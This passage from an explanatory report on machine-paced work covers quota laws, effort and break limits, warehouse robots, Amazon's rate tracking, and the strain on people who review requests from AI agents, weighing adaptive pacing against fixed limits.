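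Another reply uses the last of Miller's five kinds of instruction, the priorities that a supervisor states in advance. At the start of her shift, a picker could tell the headset to drop to sixty items an hour whenever she is five items behind. The software would start the change, as Rouse wanted, which makes the system adaptive by Scerbo's definition. But it would follow a rule that she chose when she had time to think. In cases like this, the dispute between the two camps is about who writes the rule and who can cancel it.

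Managing the control is also work. In the experiment with the ten-second key, Bailey and colleagues found that participants who pressed it more often reported a higher workload and tracked the target less well, though a heavier workload may have led them to press it more. The design made the control unusually laborious, since five minutes of relief took thirty key presses, whereas a dial stays where the worker sets it.

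Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that every prompt takes attention and that a forced takeover can protect someone who is overloaded or inattentive. That protection matters most when a delay of seconds is dangerous, as when a pilot loses consciousness and can't approve anything. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to lower her limit, she has usually lost only that time.

### A pause nobody dares to use

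Workers may have a pause button and be afraid to press it. The software might log each pause, and a supervisor might read the log. Where pay depends on output, pausing lowers a worker's pay even if nobody disapproves. Colleagues can apply pressure too, because on a line without buffers, when one person stops, the next soon has nothing to do. Karasek defined control as potential control, so a worker who never uses the button may still benefit from knowing that she could, but not if she believes that using it would count against her.

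Better design can relieve some of this pressure. Buffers keep one worker's pause from holding up another, and software can leave pauses out of individual scores. But the employer chooses the software, and *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers often feel excluded from decisions about introducing such systems. It also reports that collective representation has been effective in negotiating limits on algorithmic control, and that involving workers reduces the harm more than telling them how a system works. A union could, for instance, negotiate rules that stop the quota's clock during pauses and prevent managers from seeing who took them.

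Even with an agreement, each picker still has to decide whether to be the first to stop. One remedy is to have every headset go quiet after fifty minutes and start again only when its wearer asks, so that nobody has to explain a pause. But if the pause still counts against their quota, most pickers will probably ask for the next item right away.

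## The case for limits fixed in advance

Many labor lawyers, unions and occupational health researchers want the same limits for everyone, set before the shift begins, so that no worker has to be the first to stop. In a warehouse, for example, every picker's headset could stop giving instructions at the same time, with the quota reduced to match. A limit can be a maximum rate, a ceiling on physical effort, a compulsory break or a rule about rosters, and none of these depends on how a worker feels at a given moment.

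The main argument for fixed limits is that they depend on fewer things going right. An adaptive headset protects a picker only if its sensors register that she is struggling, and a speed dial protects her only if she dares to turn it. A limit of sixty items an hour applies even if the sensors miss her strain or she is afraid to touch the dial. She knows in the morning how hard the day can get, and her employer can plan staffing around it. An inspector can check the limit against the software's log, whereas checking that an adaptive system slowed down when it should have requires knowing how tired she was at the time. A fixed limit also needs no readings of her heart or brain, which avoids most of the legal questions about workers' data.

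In *We're Not Robots* (2025), Marta Rozmysłowicz, a Polish union representative, compares how American and Polish law restrict the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. The legal scholar Adrián Todolí-Signes has proposed programming algorithms to keep each worker's load at a healthy level. Rozmysłowicz rejects this because it would let employers leave known hazards in place. She wants employers to design the work for someone of average or mediocre speed.

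She also objects to targets that move. She says Amazon's software bases each month's minimum on what workers at the site achieved the month before. A Polish court found in 2020 that the system is built on the assumption that some workers, those at the tenth percentile, will fall short. If all hundred workers on a task speed up by a fifth, the minimum rises by a fifth the next month, and about ten of them fall below it again. A worker can lose her job after enough poor evaluations. Amazon denies that it uses quotas and says it judges individuals over a long period against the performance of the whole site.

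### What the quota laws require

US federal law does not regulate production quotas, but six states now regulate them in large warehouses. Rozmysłowicz compares the first five laws. Connecticut's governor signed the sixth in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas* (2026). A Hawaii senate committee shelved a similar bill in February 2026, according to Civil Beat's *SB 2389* (2026).

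| State | In force since | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2022 | An injury rate above the industry average allows officials to investigate |
| New York | June 2023 | Limits on a worker's idle time can count as quotas |
| Minnesota | August 2023 | Quotas must leave time for prayer |
| Washington | July 2024 | Walking time to breaks must reflect the size and layout of the building |
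| Oregon | January 2025 | No explicit ban on retaliation, unlike the four earlier laws |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Workers can sue, and fines run from $1,000 to $3,000 |

The laws define a quota broadly, as any required speed or amount of work that an employer can penalize a worker for missing. The employer must describe each quota in writing, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty, and may not punish anyone for missing a quota it never disclosed. In California, New York, Minnesota and Washington, it also may not punish a worker for missing a quota that unlawfully prevents her from taking meals, rest breaks or trips to the bathroom. A worker who suspects a breach can ask for her own speed data, usually for the last 90 days. Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* explains that in Connecticut, if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her using certain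 rights under the law, courts presume retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

None of these laws names a maximum speed. A quota of ninety items an hour can be lawful if the employer has disclosed it and it leaves enough time for breaks. Suppose the quota is 600 items in an eight-hour shift, with two ten-minute breaks. A picker who manages 80 items an hour needs seven and a half hours, which leaves 30 minutes. The breaks take 20 of those, so if her trips to a distant bathroom take another 15, she can't meet the quota and has grounds to call it unlawful. A colleague who manages 90 an hour has 80 minutes left for breaks and bathroom trips. Rozmysłowicz welcomes this because it lets each worker judge the quota by her own experience, but it also makes the limit less predictable.

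In June 2024, in California's largest case against Amazon so far, the state's Labor Commissioner announced penalties of about $6 million for 59,017 violations at two distribution centers over less than six months, at $100 each. Each violation was a failure to give a worker written notice of her quotas. Such failures are easy to prove, which is an advantage of simple rules, but a quota can still be exhausting when the employer has fully disclosed it. Business groups complain about the cost. In *Connecticut's Warehouse Mandate Is Getting National Attention for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the Yankee Institute, which opposes Connecticut's law, cites a prediction that only plaintiffs' lawyers will benefit.

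### Poland's ceiling on effort

A Polish ministerial ordinance, amended in 2018, limits the energy that physical work may require to 5,000 kilojoules a shift for women and 8,400 for men. It also limits occasional physical work to 20 kilojoules a minute for women and 30 for men. Over eight hours, the women's shift limit averages about 10 kilojoules a minute, so a woman working at the per-minute limit would use up her allowance for the shift in a little over four hours.

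In the spring of 2018, labor inspectors made unannounced visits to four Amazon warehouses in Poland. They measured how much air selected workers breathed, taking 7 to 12 samples from each person over a shift, and used the results to calculate how much energy each one burned. They issued citations for six men and five women who had exceeded the legal limit on energy use, and ordered Amazon to move them to other workstations. Two of the women, aged 59 and 63, had burned more than twice the limit.

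Amazon appealed, arguing that measuring each employee would be too burdensome and would force it to reorganize the work. It had estimated that nobody exceeded the limit, but in two of the cases the judges noted that it had generalized from one person, a 22-year-old woman 182 centimeters tall, and doubted that she was representative. The courts treated the limit as a maximum for each individual, so an average below it was no defense. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed Amazon's final appeals in 2022.

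The Polish rule fixes the limit in advance but still needs measurement, because the same packing station can be lawful for a 22-year-old and unlawful for a 59-year-old. Inspectors measure a few people on a few days, and the worker's assignment changes as a result. This is far less intrusive than a sensor worn all day. Rozmysłowicz infers from the results that the work is harder on people over forty. Every cited worker whose age she gives was over forty, but the inspectors cited only 11 people, too few to compare age groups.

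A European directive from 1989 requires employers to "adapt the work to the individual", a phrase that supporters of adaptive headsets could also quote. Rozmysłowicz reads the phrase as a duty to make the job safe for each person who does it, and says that measures protecting everyone should take priority over measures protecting one worker at a time. On that reading, an employer could add an adaptive system only after making the ordinary pace safe.

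### Breaks and rosters

Breaks are easier to regulate than effort, because checking them takes only a clock. They have also done fairly well in workplace trials. *A Field Study of Supplementary Rest Breaks for Data-Entry Operators* (Galinsky, Swanson and colleagues, 2000) followed 42 operators who switched every four weeks between two schedules. One had the usual two 15-minute breaks, and the other added a five-minute break to each hour without one, for 20 extra minutes a day. With the extra breaks, the operators reported less eyestrain and less discomfort in several parts of the body, and their output did not fall.

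In *Impact of Added Rest Breaks on the Productivity and Well Being of Workers* (2001), Dababneh, Swanson and Shell gave 30 workers at a meat-processing plant 36 extra minutes of rest a day, as either twelve three-minute breaks or four nine-minute breaks. Neither schedule reduced production. The workers preferred the nine-minute breaks, which also eased discomfort in their legs. Breaks may also prevent accidents. In *Rest Breaks and Accident Risk* (2003), Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald found that the risk of injury roughly doubled between one break and the next.

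Output may have held steady because the operators worked faster, as they did in a follow-up study by Galinsky's group, where the extra speed made up for the time lost to additional breaks. Losing 20 minutes from a 450-minute working day means working almost 5 per cent faster in the remaining time to produce the same amount. The operators may have sped up because they felt fresher, but a picker with an unchanged quota would have to speed up even if she felt no fresher. *Give Me a Break!* (Albulescu and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 22 samples, found that breaks of up to ten minutes reduced tiredness slightly but did not reliably improve performance. The case for breaks is therefore stronger for health than for output, and employers should expect to lower the quota when they add breaks.

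Short breaks do little for someone who has slept badly all week. Planners can limit that kind of fatigue with a program that predicts alertness from hours of work and sleep. The US Air Force developed one, the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool, in 2000 and 2001. It uses a model by the researcher Steven Hursh in which sleep fills a reservoir and waking hours drain it, with adjustments for the time of day and for grogginess after waking. A full reservoir holds 2,880 units and loses half a unit for each minute awake. A control-room operator who has been awake for twenty hours has lost 600 units, which leaves him at 79 per cent at best, before any deduction for working at four in the morning. Planners who use the tool try to keep people at 90 per cent or above, so they would have changed his shift in advance.

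Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006) tested the model on American railroads in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*. They applied it to the work histories of locomotive crews for the 30 days before 400 accidents that involved human factors and 1,000 that did not, without using sensors on the crews. As the predicted score fell, accidents involving human factors became more likely, and at scores of 50 or below they were 65 per cent more likely than chance. There was no such relationship for the other accidents, which suggests that the score reflected fatigue and not just dangerous routes.

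But the model predicts the average for a group, so it can't identify a driver whose baby kept him up. It also doesn't account for overload, since a well-rested picker scores well no matter how fast a pace her headset sets.

### The Ergorithm

A Danish team has tried to build a fixed rule into the software that assigns work. Warehouse workers in Denmark take instructions from a headset or a vest with a loudspeaker. According to *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm"), a project page from the country's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA), the software is meant to maximize productivity and takes no account of the working environment.

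*Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue* (2024) reports on 85 workers over 21 days. Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues used company records to find how much each person lifted each day, and sent the workers questions by text message before and after work. The workers lifted an average of 1,667 kilograms a day, with a range from zero to almost ten tonnes. On a ten-point scale, back pain after work was 0.59 points higher on days of 500 to 1,999 kilograms than on days of under 500 kilograms, and 1.26 points higher on days of five tonnes or more. Bodily fatigue showed no clear link with the load. The team recommended using company records to share the lifting more equally.

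Their answer is the Ergorithm, which Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues (2025) describe in *When the manager is an algorithm*. It gives each pallet a score from 0 to 1. A pallet scores below 0.5 if, for example, its goods are light and spread over a longer distance, and above 0.5 if they are heavy and close together. The software then alternates high- and low-scoring pallets to keep each worker's average at 0.5. A picker might get pallets of 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, where the old software could have given her 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in a row. The low-scoring pallets let her recover somewhat while she keeps working, which is meant to protect her without reducing the warehouse's output.

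So far the researchers have reported preliminary simulations, in which workers' average scores were closer to 0.5 and to one another than under the existing software. The weight they lifted each day also varied less between them, with no loss of productivity. In group interviews with managers and workers, the workers liked the idea but worried about meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good, because they were thinking of their targets and the researchers were thinking of physical strain. If the walking on a low-scoring pallet makes a picker fall behind, the pallet may not feel like a rest.

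The project was due to run until 30 September 2026, and by early December no later results had appeared. The simulations show that the software can spread the lifting, but not that this reduces back pain. The team's earlier figures give some reason to doubt that it would. Suppose one worker lifts 400 kilograms in a day and another lifts 5,200. Compared with the lightest days, the first has no extra pain and the second has 1.26 extra points, an average of 0.63. If they share the load, each lifts 2,800 kilograms, which the study links to 0.98 extra points. Sharing would then reduce the second worker's pain but raise the average. The estimates are uncertain, and very heavy days may do lasting damage that an evening questionnaire misses. Still, the Ergorithm redistributes the lifting without reducing it, so it would work best alongside a limit on the total.

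That ceiling is hard to choose. According to its protocol, the earlier study, *Physical and psychosocial work environmental risk factors of low-back pain*, was meant to identify a maximum daily load. But pain was already higher at 500 to 1,999 kilograms and changed little between 2,000 and 5,000, so the results don't suggest an obvious limit.

### Caps for people who review software agents

The same idea could apply to the reviewer whose three agents send her thirty requests an hour. Her employer could cap these at 24 an hour, a rate she can handle even when tired. At 2.1 minutes a review, she would be busy 84 per cent of the time and would answer requests, on average, about 13 minutes after they arrived. As with a permanent seven-minute interval, she would do less than she could when fresh, in this case by six requests an hour.

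A cap on the number of agents per person is simpler still. If each agent makes ten requests an hour, a cap of two allows twenty. But the cap no longer holds requests to that number if someone installs an agent that asks twice as often, so it has to be combined with a limit on requests. Developers could get around that limit by bundling ten actions into one long request. To prevent this, the employer could score requests by how much there is to check, as the Ergorithm scores pallets. Approving a one-line change might score 0.1 and approving a plan to delete customer records 0.9, and the software could alternate the two when neither is urgent. It is not known whether easy reviews restore attention as light pallets may rest the back. A run of easy approvals could instead encourage the reviewer to stop reading.

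Rotation has a precedent in warehouses. After safety inspections at Amazon, US regulators ordered the company to reduce the time people spend at individual workstations by rotating them more or adding breaks. Two reviewers could swap every hour, so that each spends 45 minutes of one hour on thirty reviews and the next hour on other work. But whoever takes over has to find out what the agents have been doing. If that takes ten minutes, five requests are waiting when she starts, and her spare time for the hour falls from 15 minutes to five.

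### People differ, and so do days

A single limit suits some people better than others. Suppose the rate that pickers can safely keep up follows a bell curve, with an average of 80 items an hour and a standard deviation of 10. A cap of 80 would be too high for half of them. A cap of 67 would protect nine in ten, but it would still be too high for a picker who can safely manage only 60, and it would hold back most of the others. Supporters of fixed limits reply that a cap is the most an employer may demand, and that slower workers should be free to go slower. That answer holds only if the employer does not penalize them for it.

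Fixed limits can account for some of the variation between days. A rule could set a lower rate for night shifts, or for the last two hours of a long shift, without measuring anybody. It can't account for a bad night's sleep or a sore shoulder. For those, the picker needs a dial, a sensor or a sympathetic team leader, and a fixed limit permits all three as long as they don't raise the pace above the cap.

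A more practical worry is that managers treat the limit as a target. If 8,400 kilojoules is officially safe, an employer has little reason to plan a shift at 6,000. Polish law tries to prevent this for quotas by forbidding employers to raise them merely because some workers exceeded them through extra effort. But enforcement depends on how the law's terms are defined. Amazon argues that the rule does not apply to it because it pays by the hour, not by the piece, an argument Rozmysłowicz calls a way around the law. Labor courts do not hear disputes over quotas, so a union can contest one only in bargaining, and Amazon declines to bargain.

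It is also hard to tell whether the American laws reduce injuries. A union report that Rozmysłowicz cites found that Amazon employed 36 per cent of US warehouse workers in 2022 and accounted for 53 per cent of the industry's serious injuries, about twice the rate elsewhere. Those figures explain why states legislated, but her comparison does not measure injuries after the laws passed. Employers supply the injury figures, and in California and Minnesota, where a rate above the industry average can bring an investigation, they have a reason to record fewer injuries. If recorded injuries fell there, researchers would need another source, such as the daily questionnaires used in the Danish study, to tell whether the work had become safer.

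## Does a pace set by machines harm people, and why?

Sensors that adjust the pace, dials that let workers set it, and fixed limits on speed each address a different source of harm. A lower maximum rate helps if the speed itself is harmful. If the harm comes from having no control over the timing, a picker whose headset slows down automatically is not much better off. If she mainly fears what a supervisor will do with her log, the rules on discipline matter more than a lower limit or automatic slowing. Researchers have rarely managed to separate these causes, because machine-paced jobs also tend to be repetitive, isolated and closely watched.

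In *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (1987), Hurrell and Colligan of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reviewed the older research on how machine pacing affects workers and employers. They point out that controlling pace involves both starting each task and deciding how long it lasts. On an assembly line, the machine does both. The reviewer with three software agents has a mixed job, because the agents start each task but she decides how long to spend on it. Few researchers had studied mixed jobs, so the older findings apply more directly to assembly-line work than to hers.

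### Sawmills, car plants and post offices

Johansson recalls in *Workplace stress* that Scandinavian trade unions heavily criticized conditions in mechanized mass production in the 1970s, and that reformers wanted better science to back their demands. In the best-known comparison, her colleagues Marianne Frankenhaeuser and Bertil Gardell studied 14 Swedish sawmill workers in machine-paced jobs and 10 who did maintenance and other work with more freedom. According to Hurrell and Colligan, the machine-paced workers had more noradrenaline in their urine, felt more irritated, and more often had psychosomatic, cardiovascular and nervous complaints. The shorter the work cycle, the higher the adrenaline. In 1978, Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström reported that adrenaline and noradrenaline were both higher in machine-paced sawmill workers than in self-paced ones.

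The first comparison covered 24 people in two different kinds of job, so it can't show that pacing was responsible. Maintenance workers also walk around and do more varied work. The hormone results are only a hint about the cause. In the ILO's encyclopaedia of occupational health, Steptoe and Pollard describe Frankenhaeuser's later proposal that adrenaline rises when work is demanding, while cortisol rises when people are distressed, for instance by a lack of control. If that is right, the extra adrenaline shows that the paced jobs were demanding, but we can infer little from it about whether the lack of control distressed anyone.

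Donald Broadbent and Dennis Gath came closer to separating the causes. They interviewed workers at a British car plant, which they chose because medical records showed many diagnoses of anxiety among people on the assembly line. Workers with repetitive jobs were more dissatisfied but not more anxious, while machine-paced workers were more anxious but not more dissatisfied. The length of the work cycle made no difference to either. This favors workers' lack of control over their timing, rather than short cycles, as the cause of the anxiety. But the study covered only one plant, where anxiety was already common.

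The largest of these studies, *Job demands and worker health in machine-paced mail sorting operations* (1985), sent questionnaires to about 12,300 US Postal Service employees at 48 locations and got roughly 6,700 usable replies. People who operated letter-sorting machines reported a heavier workload, more pressure and less satisfaction than other staff. They also reported more trouble with their eyes, necks, arms and hands, but the researchers suspected the design of the workstations and recommended an ergonomic inspection. About 48 per cent of the machine operators replied, against some 62 per cent of the others. The survey would overstate the gap between the groups if unhappy operators were more likely to reply, and understate it if they were too tired to.

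Surveys and interviews can't show what would happen if the machine ran at a different speed. The closest older study is *Stress/strain and linespeed in paced work* (1981), which covers US government inspectors at poultry plants. They checked carcasses on a line that usually ran at 15 to 23 birds a minute, which left 2.6 to 4 seconds for each bird. The inspectors reported how fast their line ran and how fast they would like it to run. Among the 418 in the analysis, tension, depression, anger and boredom were lowest when the two speeds roughly matched.

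This supports adjusting the pace to the person, since a line at 18 birds a minute would suit one inspector and strain another who preferred 15. But the researchers also concluded that machine pacing "definitely causes increased strain". Their data can't establish that, because every inspector worked on a paced line, leaving no unpaced group for comparison. Existing anxiety or depression could also have made some inspectors want a slower line.

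A fixed pace may plausibly be hard even when the average speed is comfortable, because people's speed varies from item to item. Hurrell and Colligan describe studies from the 1950s and 1960s by Conrad and by Dudley, in which people working at their own speed took much longer than usual over the occasional item. On a paced line, they have to fit those slow items into the time the machine allows. Suppose a worker in the Lego experiment needs 30 seconds a model on average, but one model in ten takes her 45. If the robot arm comes every 35 seconds, she has time to spare overall but still has to rush, or miss the arm, on the slow ones. Conrad found that paced work could match unpaced work in output when each item stayed within reach for long enough. The buffer rack likewise gives workers more time for slow items.

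Attendance records are less likely than workers' own reports to be skewed by unhappy people who complain about everything. Ferguson compared two years of records for 700 telegraphists in machine-paced jobs and 800 self-paced workers, and found significantly more absence among the telegraphists. Fried and colleagues found that people in paced jobs at a paper products factory were absent more often, whatever their wage. In laboratory experiments, people produced less or made more errors under pacing, but these experiments are short and unrealistic. Hurrell and Colligan concluded that the effects of pacing are not always negative but "seldom positive", and that self-pacing is better where there is a choice.

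*Work Pacing* (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011) reports that the engineer Gavriel Salvendy followed industrial workers for a year in the 1970s and found that 45 per cent preferred to set their own pace, 45 per cent preferred a machine to set it, and 10 per cent disliked work of any type. A pace that workers like can still be unhealthy, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every picker wants to set their own pace. Drawing on 85 studies of paced and self-paced work, the same article advises that tasks with a high mental load should be self-paced, which applies more to the reviewer than to the picker.

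### Robots in the warehouse

Warehouses allow a better test of speed because one company's sites can do the same work with different machines. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, Such Science's article on the working paper.

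*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), published by Greenwood's own George Mason University, explains the split between severe and non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, keep people off work. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and damage from repeated movements, and people who have them often move to lighter duties. Robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, which removes many of the ways to get badly hurt but leaves people with a narrower job that they do faster.

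Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common severe and lesser injuries were before. Suppose a site has four severe and four lesser injuries a year for every hundred workers. The changes that Burtch and colleagues found would leave it with 2.4 severe and 7.1 lesser injuries, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. At a site that started with six severe and two lesser injuries, the total would fall from 8 to 7.1. A single injury rate for robotic warehouses therefore combines two opposite trends. Other published comparisons seem to contradict the one by Burtch and colleagues. Engadget reported the findings of Reveal, an investigative news outlet, and Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023) gave Amazon's own figures.

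| Comparison | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe | 40% fewer |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Non-severe | 77% more |
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Serious | 50% higher rate |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Causing time off work | 18% lower |

Different definitions may explain some of the conflict with Reveal's findings. If its "serious" injuries included those that led to lighter duties, it would have counted many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. But even then, the combined rate would rise by half only if there had been more than three non-severe injuries for every severe one. Robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, age and the goods they handle, and all of these differences would affect a comparison of averages. Amazon's figures come from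 a later year, and the company has an interest in the result.

The better evidence on speed comes from busy periods. Lesser injuries rose most sharply at the robotic sites around Prime Day and the winter holidays, and sprains and strains rose relative to cuts and fractures. A permanent difference between sites, such as an older building, can't explain a seasonal rise. Burtch and colleagues attribute the extra injuries at least partly to the pace. Workers' online posts fit this explanation, since people at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" but described pick rates two to three times as high in some cases. However, busy periods also bring longer hours and new staff, and robots were not assigned to warehouses at random.

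Amazon's internal research also links speed to injury. A December 2024 report by the Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, describes two company studies. One, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before the risk of a lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a separate study of Amazon workers, reports from online discussions that new pickers are normally expected to exceed 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. If each item takes one such movement, a picker at 200 an hour reaches the limit just before the end of her shift, and one at 420 reaches it in about four and a half hours.

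The other study, Project Soteria, examined two policies Amazon adopted during the pandemic, giving workers more time off and no longer disciplining those who missed speed requirements. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them, but its leaders declined, partly because productivity might suffer. Amazon rejects the Senate report's contentions and accuses Sanders of misleading the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

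This is about as close as anyone has come to testing what happens when the threat of discipline is removed. It doesn't separate the effect of fear from the effect of speed, though, because people who no longer fear a warning will probably slow down, and slower work may be what protected them. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses at the same time. The distinction may not matter much to a company deciding what to do, since relaxing discipline seems to be one way to reduce speed.

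### When the speed is the same

For *Unfulfilled* (2025), Alex Kowalski, a labor researcher at Cornell University, surveyed 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one US online retailer. About a third of the company's sites use robots, a third use conveyor belts, and at the rest people pull carts by hand. Kowalski found no significant difference in productivity standards or actual output among the three types of site.

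Workers at the robotic sites nonetheless reported less authority over decisions, less use of their skills and less support from supervisors and colleagues than workers at the cart sites. They were also less satisfied, more worried about losing their jobs and more inclined to quit. Their answers resembled those from the conveyor sites. Speed can't account for the difference, so Kowalski blames the way the robots direct the work. A worker can start and stop the robot, but she has to wait for it before beginning the next task and can't choose the route. A picker with a cart chooses her route and pace, though she has to haul a load that can weigh hundreds of pounds.

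Loss of control seems to explain these results better than monitoring does. The robots, unlike the carts, show people their productivity as they work, but workers at the conveyor sites, where the belts have no such display, reported similarly low authority and satisfaction. Workers also fared worse with robots that bring shelves to them at a small fixed station than with robots that travel around the building with them, so confinement seems to matter too.

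Kowalski did not measure injuries or hormones, and he describes his findings as correlational. Managers did not choose sites for robots at random, though he found little sign that they picked ones with worse jobs. The workers with robots did not report higher psychological demands than the cart workers, and the estimate was, if anything, lower. In Karasek's terms, robots seem to have moved people towards passive jobs.

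### Being timed at Amazon

EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson, of Syracuse University, studied what it is like to work under a rate. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 sites in 12 states. She had no access to the warehouses.

The software tracks workers through their scanners. Workers scan their badges at the start, then the shelf, the item and the container, and the software times the gaps between scans. It then calculates a rate in items per hour, which some workstations show on the screen all day. A gap of more than a few minutes counts as "time off task", and the worker has to explain it to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Another said that reaching 99.6 per cent of the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Breaks also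 count against the rate, so someone expected to pick 200 items an hour has to make up 50 items for a 15-minute break.

Speed is part of what these workers dislike, but much of what they describe is uncertainty about how their work is recorded. Scanners log people out without warning, and when a conveyor breaks down, the idle time is recorded as the worker's. Managers can correct the data, so several workers thought it important to be on good terms with them. *Work Pacing* calls uncertainty the largest contributor to stress and recommends feedback on performance as the remedy. But feedback at Amazon was constant, and one worker said it put "too much pressure on a number in my mind". The display shows her how fast she is going, but not how a manager will judge a bad hour.

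The workers respond with what they call tricks. A picker who gets a scattered route logs out for five minutes so the software gives it to somebody else. Another prints the barcodes for a shelf and its items and scans them in one place. A worker who needs the bathroom leaves a menu open on the screen, because that time doesn't count, or asks a neighbor to scan an item for him. Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play with their quotas. The games make the day more bearable and give people a little control, while mostly serving the company's targets.

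The tricks also make scan data unreliable for a system that adapts to workers. If the software judges how a picker is coping by the gap between her scans, a picker who has printed her barcodes will look fresh and fast, and one whose neighbor scans for her can rest without the software detecting it. Workers have good reason to keep using these tricks while the same data can get them fired.

Cheon and Erickson's sixteen participants, recruited from online forums, can't show how common any of this is, and people who are content with their jobs may post less. Many others refused to talk, citing confidentiality agreements or exhaustion. The study also didn't include a warehouse with the same speeds and no tracking. It adds to the injury figures by suggesting how monitoring could do harm without any change in the official pace, since workers who distrust the record or the manager reading it may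 work faster than the rate requires.

### Offices, where nobody holds a stopwatch

The office studies are newer, and the pressure in them is harder to trace. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, published early results in *Harvard Business Review* from eight months at an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye was regularly on site, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts, who writes for the school, that the researchers began without a theory of whether AI reduces work or adds to it.

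The researchers found that people worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some did jobs that would previously have gone to a colleague. Others typed a prompt at lunch or in the evening because it took only a moment, and so lost the pauses that used to break up the day. Many kept several things going at once, with one or more AI agents working in the background while they sat in a meeting. People described a sense of momentum while they were working, but looking back over a longer period, they felt busier and less able to switch off.

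The usual explanations don't fit this case well. There was no quota, and the workers had a good deal of control, which should have protected them according to Karasek's model. Instead, it seems to have let them overload themselves. This is a problem for the view that workers should set the pace, since that control does little to help someone who enjoys speeding up. Ye suggests something between worker control and a fixed limit. She wants teams to agree on pauses before major decisions, batch updates that aren't urgent and protect time for talking to one another.

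The study has no comparison group. A growing technology firm might have sped up anyway, and the people keenest on AI may have been those who already worked through lunch. It is also only partly a case of machine pacing. If an agent finishes its task while its user is at lunch, work is waiting for her, but nobody penalizes her for leaving it there, at least at first. Ye warns that extra effort can become the expected standard, which would make the pressure more like a quota.

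Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies to measure the strain. The consulting firm BCG ran the survey with researchers from the University of California, Riverside, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People whose work involved closely overseeing AI reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Respondents described a buzzing or foggy feeling, headaches and slower decisions, according to Shibu's *Do You Have ‘Brain Fry’?* (2026).

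The differences are moderate. If someone who does little overseeing would rate her mental effort at 50 out of 100, 14 per cent more is 57. The differences also come from a single survey in which people described themselves, so it's unclear whether the overseeing or the strain came first. Employers may assign agents to the people who already have the most work. The researchers also define "brain fry" as fatigue caused by using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity, so a tired respondent who says the description fits her is also agreeing that AI caused her fatigue.

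Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the reviewer's queue, where a fourth agent is enough to swamp her. The number of things a person has to watch seems to matter even when nobody is timing the person. The effect is not inevitable, though, since people reported less workload in one of the tasks they did with the system Tang and colleagues built. Unlike three agents that all need approval, that system asked for people's input only when it needed it.

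### Will people get used to it?

One objection to the office findings is that the strain is temporary. People are new to software agents, the agents are clumsy, and nobody has yet worked out sensible habits for supervising them. On this view, the strain will fade with experience, as it did with other tools, so employers should not build sensors or limits to address it.

Some of the harm probably will fade. People become less uncertain as they learn how a system behaves, and they get faster after the first weeks of any job. Sore tendons are different, because a picker who has learned the work perfectly still makes the same movements. The postal research is the one fairly direct test of the objection over several years. *Comparison of biochemical and survey results of a four year study* (1981) covers 52 post office employees who had never used a letter-sorting machine. Satisfaction fell steadily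 and boredom rose with years on the job. The more experienced group also scored higher for anger and depression. Blood and urine tests showed no trend.

The study of new postal workers was small and their work was dull, and their satisfaction might have fallen in any job once the novelty wore off. But the study doesn't show people adapting. Where a workforce does seem to have adapted, the people who remain after ten years may be those whom the pace suited from the start. Hurrell and Colligan cite reports that older workers tend to move away from paced jobs, and a survey of 95 large manufacturers that found the highest turnover among paced employees.

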